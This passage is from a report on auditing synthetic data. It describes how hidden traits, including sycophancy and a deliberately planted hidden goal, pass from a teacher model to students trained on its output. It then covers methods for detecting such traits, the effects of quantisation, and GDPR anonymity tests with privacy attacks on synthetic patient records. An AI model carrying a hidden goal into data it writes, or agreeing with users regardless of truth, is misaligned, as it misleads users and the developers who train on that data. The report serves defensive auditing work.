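A simple average would point mostly towards the skill. After the division, the trait dominates by a factor of more than 100.

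Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals, reasoning problems and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. In every case they report, at least one removal strength eliminated the animal preference without harming performance on the task. To find out what the direction represented, they pushed the model much further along it, until the model began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is.

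The method always returns a direction, whether or not there is a trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the teacher always has the trait. The experiments used a single model and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, which made the trait about as consistent as it could be. A hospital that buys one dataset from an unknown supplier could not use STIFLE.

### Testing the trained model

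An auditor can also train a model on the data and look for changes in its behaviour. The audit that trains a second model to find faint traces of canaries works this way, but in that case the auditor knows what to look for. If the trait is unknown, the auditor has to guess which questions to ask the model.

A good guess about which trait a student model has picked up can still be wrong. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed a student's probability of naming each of 30 animals, cities or colours. In 678 of 900 tests, some other answer gained more, relative to its starting probability, than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could make its student favour green. Testing for a whole family of traits is therefore safer than testing only for the suspected one.

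The form of the question also affects what a test detects. Egan and colleagues saw little sign that preferences had passed to the student through reasoning problems until they asked the student to reason before naming an animal.

Madl compared tests before and after training, without telling the auditor what the trait was. The results depended on the kind of trait:

| Trait | Before training | After training |
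|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition in a small network | found (AUC 0.997) | – |
| Preference for a single word | unreliable (AUC 0.94 in Pythia, 0.49 in Qwen) | found (AUC 0.999 in Pythia, 0.996 in Qwen) |
| Agreeing with users' false claims | weak signal only | anomaly detected but not identified |

In the first case, a teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same random starting parameters learned only to copy some of the teacher's other outputs on images of pure noise, but could then also recognise digits. Before training the student, Madl measured whether its first update would point in the direction the teacher's parameters had changed. This score almost perfectly separated the kinds of noise that passed on the skill from those that did not.

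In language models, the same score was no better than chance on Qwen. It did better on Pythia, but it did not measure the cause. A student built from a separately trained version of the model scored only a quarter as high, yet acquired the preference just as fully. An auditor relying on the score would have wrongly called that student safe.

After training, single-word preferences were easy to find. Madl compared the student's probability for every word in its vocabulary with the probabilities from students trained without a trait, then looked for the largest increases. The preferred word was among the top five for all 32 students on both models.

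The third trait is a form of sycophancy in which the model agrees with users whether or not they are right. Madl removed words such as "yes" and "no" from the training signal, but the student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. The scan detected a change, but no single word represents this behaviour, and suppressing the words the scan flagged left the behaviour intact. An auditor who already suspected sycophancy could test for it directly, which is how Madl measured it.

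Most of these students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each word, which contain more information than published text. Students trained on number sequences written by the teacher still picked up its single-word preferences, but far more weakly. The data for the sycophancy test still contained users' claims, so they were more closely related to the trait than lists of numbers would be.

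### Results that change with numerical precision

Test results for a trained model may not hold for the version people use, because developers often quantise models, storing their parameters with fewer bits to save memory. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (November 2026), Masud and Shefa measured a preference for pandas that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had picked up from number sequences. The table gives the approximate probability that the model named pandas as its favourite.

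| Precision | Trained on the panda teacher's numbers | Trained on neutral numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 55% | 17% |
| 8 bits | 57% | 17% |
| 4 bits, HQQ method | 64% | 17% |
| 4 bits, NF4 method | 29% | 18% |

The two 4-bit methods introduced rounding errors of almost the same size but changed the preference in opposite directions. When the researchers shuffled the errors among nearby parameters, the gap between the trained and neutral models ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size. Both methods preserved over 99% of the change made by training, so an auditor who examined only the parameters would not have predicted that the methods would affect the preference differently.

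Preferences the model learned from text openly praising pandas were much steadier, possibly because they required smaller changes to the parameters. The study covers only one model and one harmless preference, but repeating a test on the compressed version takes little effort.

### Other model families and realistic traits

It is still unclear how far traits pass between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of small experiments with number sequences and counted the student models that showed a stronger preference than every student in the control group.

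| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between models without a shared starting point, but the effect is usually small. Results for larger models fit this pattern. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction, but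 an effect of one or two percentage points would be easy to miss.

Traits seem to pass between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers, and the findings on language are more relevant to a hospital's notes. Gisler and colleagues point out, though, that in one such study the text still contained associations with the trait after filtering, some of which a careful reader might have caught.

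Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, and Cloud and colleagues call the traits they tested simplistic. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a more practical trait, the ability to count letters in words. A student trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in a modified version of the experiment. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%.

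*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that models trained on synthetic data about AI agents did worse on most of the safety benchmarks. Both the model that generated the data and the prompts it was given affected which traits the trained models acquired. The paper calls for methods of finding hidden traits in such data, both when the traits are known in advance and when they aren't.

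### Tracking where the data came from

If inspection cannot show that a dataset is free of unwanted traits, its origin may be more informative. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data come from. Gisler and colleagues similarly propose tracking which model generated the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits, but they did not test whether this works better than inspecting the data.

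Developers can use provenance records to check whether the model that generated the data is related to the one they plan to train. The risk of passing on traits is greatest when the two are related. The hospital could publish its model's name and version, any fine-tuning, and the prompts it used. A developer planning to train the same base model on the notes would then know to be careful, or could choose a different base model.

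However, records help only if they are complete and accurate. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden goal, use it to write useful training data and publish the data. Such an attacker would have no reason to describe the model truthfully.

Testing the generating model, or teacher, can also miss a trait, because an auditor who does not know what the trait is will not know what to ask. The strength of a trait in the teacher also does not reliably predict how much of it a student will acquire. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears, then trained students on the teachers' word probabilities. When the statements came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about equally biased, but the student acquired much less of the preference. When the statements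 were in the first person, the teacher's preference was stronger but the student's was weaker. They conclude that an auditor needs to examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour, but a hospital that uses a commercial model will rarely have access to those data.

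## Legal tests of anonymity and the evidence behind privacy claims

A hospital that publishes synthetic records usually wants to call them anonymous. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. Researchers can therefore use the hospital's synthetic records without following the GDPR if the records are anonymous; otherwise, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing them.

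### The three European tests

In 2014, a group of European regulators published an opinion that set out three tests of anonymity: whether anyone can single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer facts about a person. The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adopted a draft revision in July 2026. The final text is meant to replace the 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

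The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) restate the tests as three conditions:

- No record isolation: the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single person.
- No linkage: nobody can match a record with information about the same person from another source.
- No inference: nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful one could also affect that person's rights or interests, and it depends on the data instead of on general knowledge.

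Data count as anonymous if they meet all three conditions. They may still be anonymous if they fail one, provided further analysis shows that the failure does not make anyone identifiable.

The first two conditions are hard to apply to synthetic data because a synthetic row is not a record of any real person. The EDPB therefore discusses synthetic data under inference. It is concerned that someone could search the data using what they already know about a person and learn something new. Learning that a person was in the original dataset also counts as inference. For example, if someone analyses a rowing club's supposedly anonymous data and finds that Alex was in the original, they learn that Alex belongs to the club.

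The chance of identification has to be insignificant for every person in the dataset, though it does not have to be zero. An attack on a large dataset can therefore succeed by exposing one person, provided the attacker can tell which person it has exposed. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker estimates the salaries of everyone in an organisation and gets one employee's right, but this does not violate the third condition because the attacker cannot tell which estimate is correct. This is another reason to report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate instead of an AUC.

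### Turning the tests into attacks

Anonymeter, a software tool published in 2023, tests all three risks by attack, as Opoku and Banahene mention. Applied to the hospital's table, such attacks work roughly like this:

- Singling out: the attacker looks for values that occur only once in the synthetic data and guesses that exactly one real patient has them. In the distance-check example, one synthetic row had Fabry disease. The guess is right for the training records, which include patient D, and wrong for the holdout records, where nobody has the disease.
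- Linkage: the attacker has two files about the same patients, one with ages and districts and the other with diagnoses and treatments. The attacker finds the synthetic row most similar to each entry and pairs up entries that lead to the same row.
- Inference: the attacker knows a patient's age, district and treatment, finds the synthetic row that matches them best, and guesses that the patient has the diagnosis in that row.

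Any of these attacks can succeed by luck or through general medical knowledge, so the auditor repeats each one on holdout patients. If an attack succeeds on a share a<sub>T</sub> of training patients and a share a<sub>H</sub> of holdout patients, the excess risk is

$$\frac{a_T-a_H}{1-a_H}.$$

The denominator is the largest improvement the attack could have made over its result on the holdout patients. An excess risk of 0 means training patients are no more exposed than anyone else, and 1 means the attack always succeeds on them.

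### When an accurate guess is not a leak

Suppose an attacker uses three releases to guess whether patients have diabetes. The test of each release uses 1,000 training patients and 1,000 holdout patients.

| Release | Correct, training patients | Correct, holdout patients | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 2 | 91% | 82% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 55% | 50% | 0.10 |

Guesses from release 1 are much more accurate than those from release 3, but only release 3 leaks information about the people in its training data. An attacker can learn from release 1 how diabetes relates to age, district and treatment, and can use this to guess equally well for people whose records the generator never received. Guesses from release 3 are poor, but they are five points more accurate for people in the training data than for people outside it. With 1,000 patients in each group, that gap is unlikely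 to be due to chance.

The EDPB makes the same distinction. In its example, a bank learns from an anonymised dataset that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay loans, and concludes that a new applicant is a high risk. The applicant was never in the dataset, so the conclusion does not count against the dataset's anonymity. But the conclusion is still personal data about the applicant, and the bank has to treat it as such.

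To find out whether a conclusion depends on someone's record, the EDPB would ideally trace how the attacker reached it. If that is impossible, the auditor can compare versions of the release made with and without the person's record. This is the comparison behind differential privacy and the membership game, so it also takes many runs of the generator. If the original data no longer exist, the hospital can show that the same conclusion follows from general knowledge.

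Comparing training patients with holdout patients takes less computation than rerunning the generator, but it only gives an average across patients. Suppose ten patients in each group have a rare disease, and the attack is right about all ten in the training group and none in the holdout group. If it is equally accurate in both groups for everyone else, the overall gap is one percentage point. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 1.7 points in release 1, so the auditor would miss the leak. Anonymity has to hold for everyone, so the auditor should also report results for unusual patients separately.

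In its draft, the EDPB sets no numerical limit on how much a person's record may change an attacker's conclusion. It asks only whether the change is significant enough to affect what someone does. The differential privacy parameter ε sets such a limit exactly, but regulators have not decided how small ε must be.

Facts about a whole dataset, such as a hospital's infection rate, are usually not personal data, so legal tests of anonymity do not cover them. An exception is a fact that applies to everyone in a known group. If a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical of it.

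### Anonymous to whom

The EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applies this to a hospital that removes identifying details from patient records and sends them to an independent research institute. For the institute, the records are personal data if it could realistically identify the patients. The hospital may still have to treat the same records as personal data because it has the originals.

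Who could obtain the synthetic data affects which attacks an auditor should run. If one institute keeps the data on a secure server, the hospital can consider only what that institute's staff and anyone else likely to obtain the file could do. If the hospital publishes the data, it has to consider everyone, including patients' relatives, investigative journalists and criminals. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB accepts it only as an addition to technical protection.

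In the draft, the EDPB also cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, which weakens the common objection that nobody would go to the trouble of a shadow-model attack. It judges that time and cost rarely prevent anyone from running known techniques, and expects AI agents to lower the cost further. Obtaining enough auxiliary data can still be an obstacle, and the hospital may take that into account.

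### What regulators require

If the hospital publishes its generator, the EDPB's earlier *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies more directly. In it, the regulators concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if the chances of extracting training patients' data from the model and of obtaining such data through queries, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. Slaughter and May's *AI Development Meets GDPR* notes that the opinion refers back to the 2014 tests.

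National regulators decide each case by reviewing the developer's documentation. The opinion lists methods that developers may use as evidence, but the list is neither compulsory nor complete. According to Fox Rothschild's *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024), it includes tests against membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data. Under the 2026 draft, organisations should also keep records of how they anonymised data and tested the result.

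The evidence on the UK is weaker. *Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) reports that British regulators, like European ones, refuse to presume that synthetic data are anonymous and want a case-by-case assessment, but both documents it cites for this come from EU bodies.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, recommends testing in two stages. The first, which it calls smoke testing, is a set of quick searches for exact copies, close matches and copied outliers. The second consists of singling-out, linkage, inference and membership attacks, with a stated attacker in mind. Its guide also advises setting aside a control group before training the generator.

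The guide's suggestion to compare attacks on the synthetic data with attacks on the real data could mislead an auditor. It says that equal success may be due to the characteristics of the dataset rather than a privacy leak. But if an attacker can learn as much from the synthetic table as from the real one, releasing the synthetic table protects the hospital's patients no better than publishing their records. The comparison with holdout patients avoids this problem.

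Utah's privacy law excludes synthetic data by definition. A 2024 act added the exclusion from 1 May of that year, according to Akin Gump's *Utah Updates Consumer Privacy and Protection Acts with AI Focused Provisions*. The Utah Code's *13-61-101 Definitions* (2026) classifies synthetic data as "deidentified data", which are not personal data. It defines synthetic data as data that an algorithm or statistical model generates and that "does not contain personal data".

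The law's definition of synthetic data is circular. The law exempts a company's synthetic data, but data count as synthetic only if they contain no personal data. Personal data include anything that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person. The exemption is therefore narrower than Zhao and colleagues' description of it, which covers any data without direct identifiers. A release that exposed a patient with a rare disease might not qualify. But this section of the law includes no test, so a company could assume that its data qualify.

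| Document | Status | Attack-based test |
|---|---|---|
| EU anonymisation guidelines | draft, 2026 | assess known techniques; no particular attack or pass mark |
| EU opinion on AI models | adopted 2024 | counts as evidence, but optional |
| Singapore guide | advice | recommended after quick checks |
| Utah privacy law | binding | none named |

None of these documents requires testing with a particular attack. The European draft comes closest, since a hospital can hardly assess known re-identification techniques without considering the published attacks on synthetic data, though the hospital could still choose weak ones.

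### Privacy claims in papers and products

Zhao and colleagues argue that many researchers and companies assume that synthetic data is automatically private, when they should treat privacy as a claim that needs evidence. To see how common this assumption is, they searched 18,205 papers from three major AI conferences in 2024 and 2025: 9,321 from NeurIPS, 5,867 from ICML and 3,017 from ACL.

Their software found papers that use synthetic data by searching for phrases such as "synthetic dataset", then searched those papers for privacy language, such as "GDPR" or "confidential", and for signs of evidence, such as "differential privacy" or "membership inference". At every conference, a substantial share of the papers used privacy language without any sign of evidence. At ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data combined privacy language with a formal guarantee or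 an attack.

Keyword searches are a crude measure of what a paper claims. The search counted any word beginning with "anonym" as privacy language, so it would count a link to an anonymous code repository, such as the one in Zhao and colleagues' paper. It also counted "epsilon" as a sign of formal privacy, although the symbol has many other uses in machine learning. These errors bias the result in opposite directions. The researchers note that nearly all NeurIPS papers contain privacy language because the conference requires ethics statements. The survey is therefore better evidence that few papers test privacy than that many make false claims about it.

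The paper also classifies seven commercial products by what their makers' websites say:

| Product | Differential privacy | Check on the privacy claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tonic.ai | mentioned | none |
| Hazy (SAS) | mentioned | unverified |
| YData | used in sampling | company's own tests |
| Gretel | optional | company's own tests and a cloud partner |
| Syntho | none | outside evaluation |
| MOSTLY AI | optional | security certificates |
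| DataCebo | explicit, with a stated ε | audit tool included |

Some entries are unreliable. The paper's appendix contradicts its table by saying that MOSTLY AI offers no differential privacy. The table also calls Syntho's privacy guarantee "audited", but according to the appendix, the outside experts assessed data quality, and Syntho's website mentions no privacy audit. DataCebo has the strongest entry, but a stated ε is still a claim about software that can contain errors.

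MOSTLY AI has certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an assessment of a company's controls for data security and privacy. They cover how the company protects the data it holds, including who can log in to its servers. This matters to a hospital that uploads real patient records, because they could be stolen directly from those servers.

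Neither certificate's assessment compares the synthetic data with the training records, so neither measures what the generator reveals. A company could guard the hospital's records perfectly, train a generator that copies 500 of them into a public release, and still hold both valid certificates.

### A minimum standard for privacy claims

Zhao and colleagues propose that authors first state why they use synthetic data. If it is only a practical way to reduce exposure, they need no further justification. If they present it as evidence of privacy, they should meet three conditions, which the paper calls the Minimum Privacy Claim Standard:

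- Threat model: who the attacker is and what the claim says they cannot infer.
- Scope: which risks the claim covers and which it leaves out.
- Evidence: at least one of a differential privacy guarantee with its ε, an audit by attack, or a report of the risk to different groups.

The hospital could write: "We tested whether an outsider with our software and 10,000 similar records could tell if any of our 50 most unusual patients was in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best of five attacks identified 2% of those patients. We did not test whether the release reveals our infection rate." Unlike "our data are privacy-preserving", this statement is specific enough for another researcher to try to disprove it with a sixth attack.

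The standard makes a claim testable but does not require a strong test. An author could meet it with a guarantee of ε = 1000, or with a density attack that barely beats guessing on the generator being tested. Readers would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

Zhao and colleagues discuss three objections to their position. One is that synthetic data are a practical way to reduce risk, and requiring an audit every time could prevent useful work. This objection is reasonable, since a hospital that gives a software contractor synthetic records instead of real ones usually exposes much less, even if an attack could still identify some patients. A full shadow-model audit might also take longer than the contractor's project. The researchers accept this use as long as nobody later cites it as proof of privacy.

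Others argue that people can reasonably treat the data as safer than the originals if tests find no leak, since every evaluation is incomplete and a negative result may be the best evidence available. Zhao and colleagues agree that such results are informative but object to treating them as final. The strength of a negative result depends on what the test could have detected. Passing a distance check is weak evidence of safety because many leaking releases also pass. A strong attack that finds no leak for the most unusual patients provides better evidence, especially if the auditor has shown that the same attack detects a deliberately planted leak.

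Privacy claims need testing even when authors disclose what their synthetic data do and do not protect, because a sincere disclosure can be wrong. In the audit by Annamalai and colleagues, the developers of the faulty generators had disclosed a precise ε, and only testing revealed that it was false. Zhao and colleagues partly agree that disclosure is enough, because clear disclosure would prevent many misunderstandings.

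### Scores that combine privacy with other goals

Some researchers have proposed complete procedures for approving a release. The one in *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs* (Belgodere, Dognin and colleagues, 2023) ends in a single score, the trustworthiness index, which covers fidelity to the real data, privacy, usefulness, fairness and robustness (how well a model trained on the data withstands inputs designed to fool it).

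The auditor measures each quality in several ways and combines the results into a number π between 0 and 1. Managers and governance staff then give each quality a weight ω, with the weights adding up to 1. The index is

$$\tau=\prod_T \pi_T^{\,\omega_T},$$

where T runs over the five qualities. Multiplying the numbers makes it harder for a high score on one quality to hide a very low score on another. The auditor ranks the candidate datasets by this index and writes a report, which the organisation can send to a regulator or an outside certifier.

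Belgodere and colleagues calculate their privacy score from the number of exact copies and the distances between synthetic records and their nearest training records, so it has the weaknesses of any distance check. They also scale each measurement by comparing the synthetic datasets with one another, so a score of 1 identifies the best candidate in the group but does not show that it is safe. Their framework allows other measures, so a hospital could add membership attacks.

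A more basic problem is that the index lets usefulness make up for a lack of privacy. The researchers tested their generators on intensive-care records from about 40,000 patients. The table shows three of these generators, scored with an index that weights privacy and usefulness equally and ignores the other qualities.

| Generator | Privacy | Usefulness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 3, first version | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
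| No privacy protection | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| ε = 3, second version | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The unprotected generator ranks above one of the differentially private ones on the index because its data are more useful. That may be a sensible way to choose data for use inside the hospital, but it doesn't justify calling a release anonymous, because under the GDPR a patient is no less identifiable when the data are useful. The hospital could first use attacks to exclude unsafe candidates, then rank the rest with the index.

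In 2025, Pilgram and 14 colleagues, including Domingo-Ferrer, published a consensus framework of privacy metrics for synthetic data. Zhao and colleagues cite it to support their criticisms that distance measures can look acceptable while membership attacks succeed, and that averages can hide the risk to particular groups.

### Fixing the rules before the audit

An auditor who chooses the tests and pass marks after seeing the results can make almost any release pass. Opoku and Banahene's AuditLock procedure prevents this by fixing both in advance. It tests whether synthetic data are useful rather than private, but parts of its design would also suit a privacy audit.

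The data owner keeps back some real records for the audit. Before anyone opens them, the owner records the intended use, the candidate datasets, the analyses and the largest acceptable error for each analysis, called the tolerance. The auditor then trains one prediction model on the synthetic data and another on real data, and compares their errors on the audit records. If Δ̂ is the measured difference in error and h is the allowance for chance, a candidate passes when

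$$|\hat\Delta|+h\le\tau,$$

where τ is now the tolerance. The allowance covers all candidates and analyses together, so testing more of them makes it larger.

The audit also includes two controls. One is deliberately bad data, which has to fail. It is made by sampling each column separately, which destroys the relationships between columns. The other is a fresh sample of real records, which has to pass. In a test on census survey records from Ohio with a tolerance of 0.010, the error difference was at least 0.086 for the bad data and at most 0.004 for the fresh real records, so the test could tell good data from bad. A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical generator, passed with a difference of at most 0.007. None of the 12 datasets that CTGAN and TVAE generated for Ohio and Georgia passed, although these models had only 4,000 training records and used default settings.

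The controls are most valuable when they give the wrong result. In a test on records from 130 US hospitals, data with the relationships between columns destroyed still passed comfortably, because the prediction model hardly used those relationships. Opoku and Banahene excluded the case. Without the control, they might have reported that other generators had passed a meaningful test.

The result can also depend on the tolerance chosen. In Ohio, the researchers calculated a tolerance of 0.0054 from earlier data and rounded it up to 0.010. Without the rounding, the copula would have failed.

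Passing the audit is not evidence of privacy. A generator that copied its training records would pass, because a model trained on the copies would perform just like one trained on the originals. The audit can also leak information if it returns too many results, as with the companies that let customers score datasets repeatedly. In simulations with 200 to 800 audit records, an attacker who knew whose records were included recovered every hidden yes-or-no value, using about 0.6 queries per record when the answers were exact. The owner therefore has to limit the number and precision of the results.

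In a privacy version, the hospital would choose the attacks, the target patients and the highest acceptable success rate before anyone tested the release. The audit would have to fail a set of training records disguised as synthetic data, a control *CoRTeC* used to check its attacks, and pass a set of fresh records from other patients. If the attacks missed the copied training records, the auditor would discard the result instead of reporting that the release was safe.

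Someone outside the hospital should keep the record of these choices. Opoku and Banahene kept their own log and had it publicly timestamped only after the audits, so readers have to trust them about what they decided beforehand. A regulator reviewing a hospital's claim of anonymity would likewise have to trust the hospital, unless the hospital had deposited its plan with a third party before the test.
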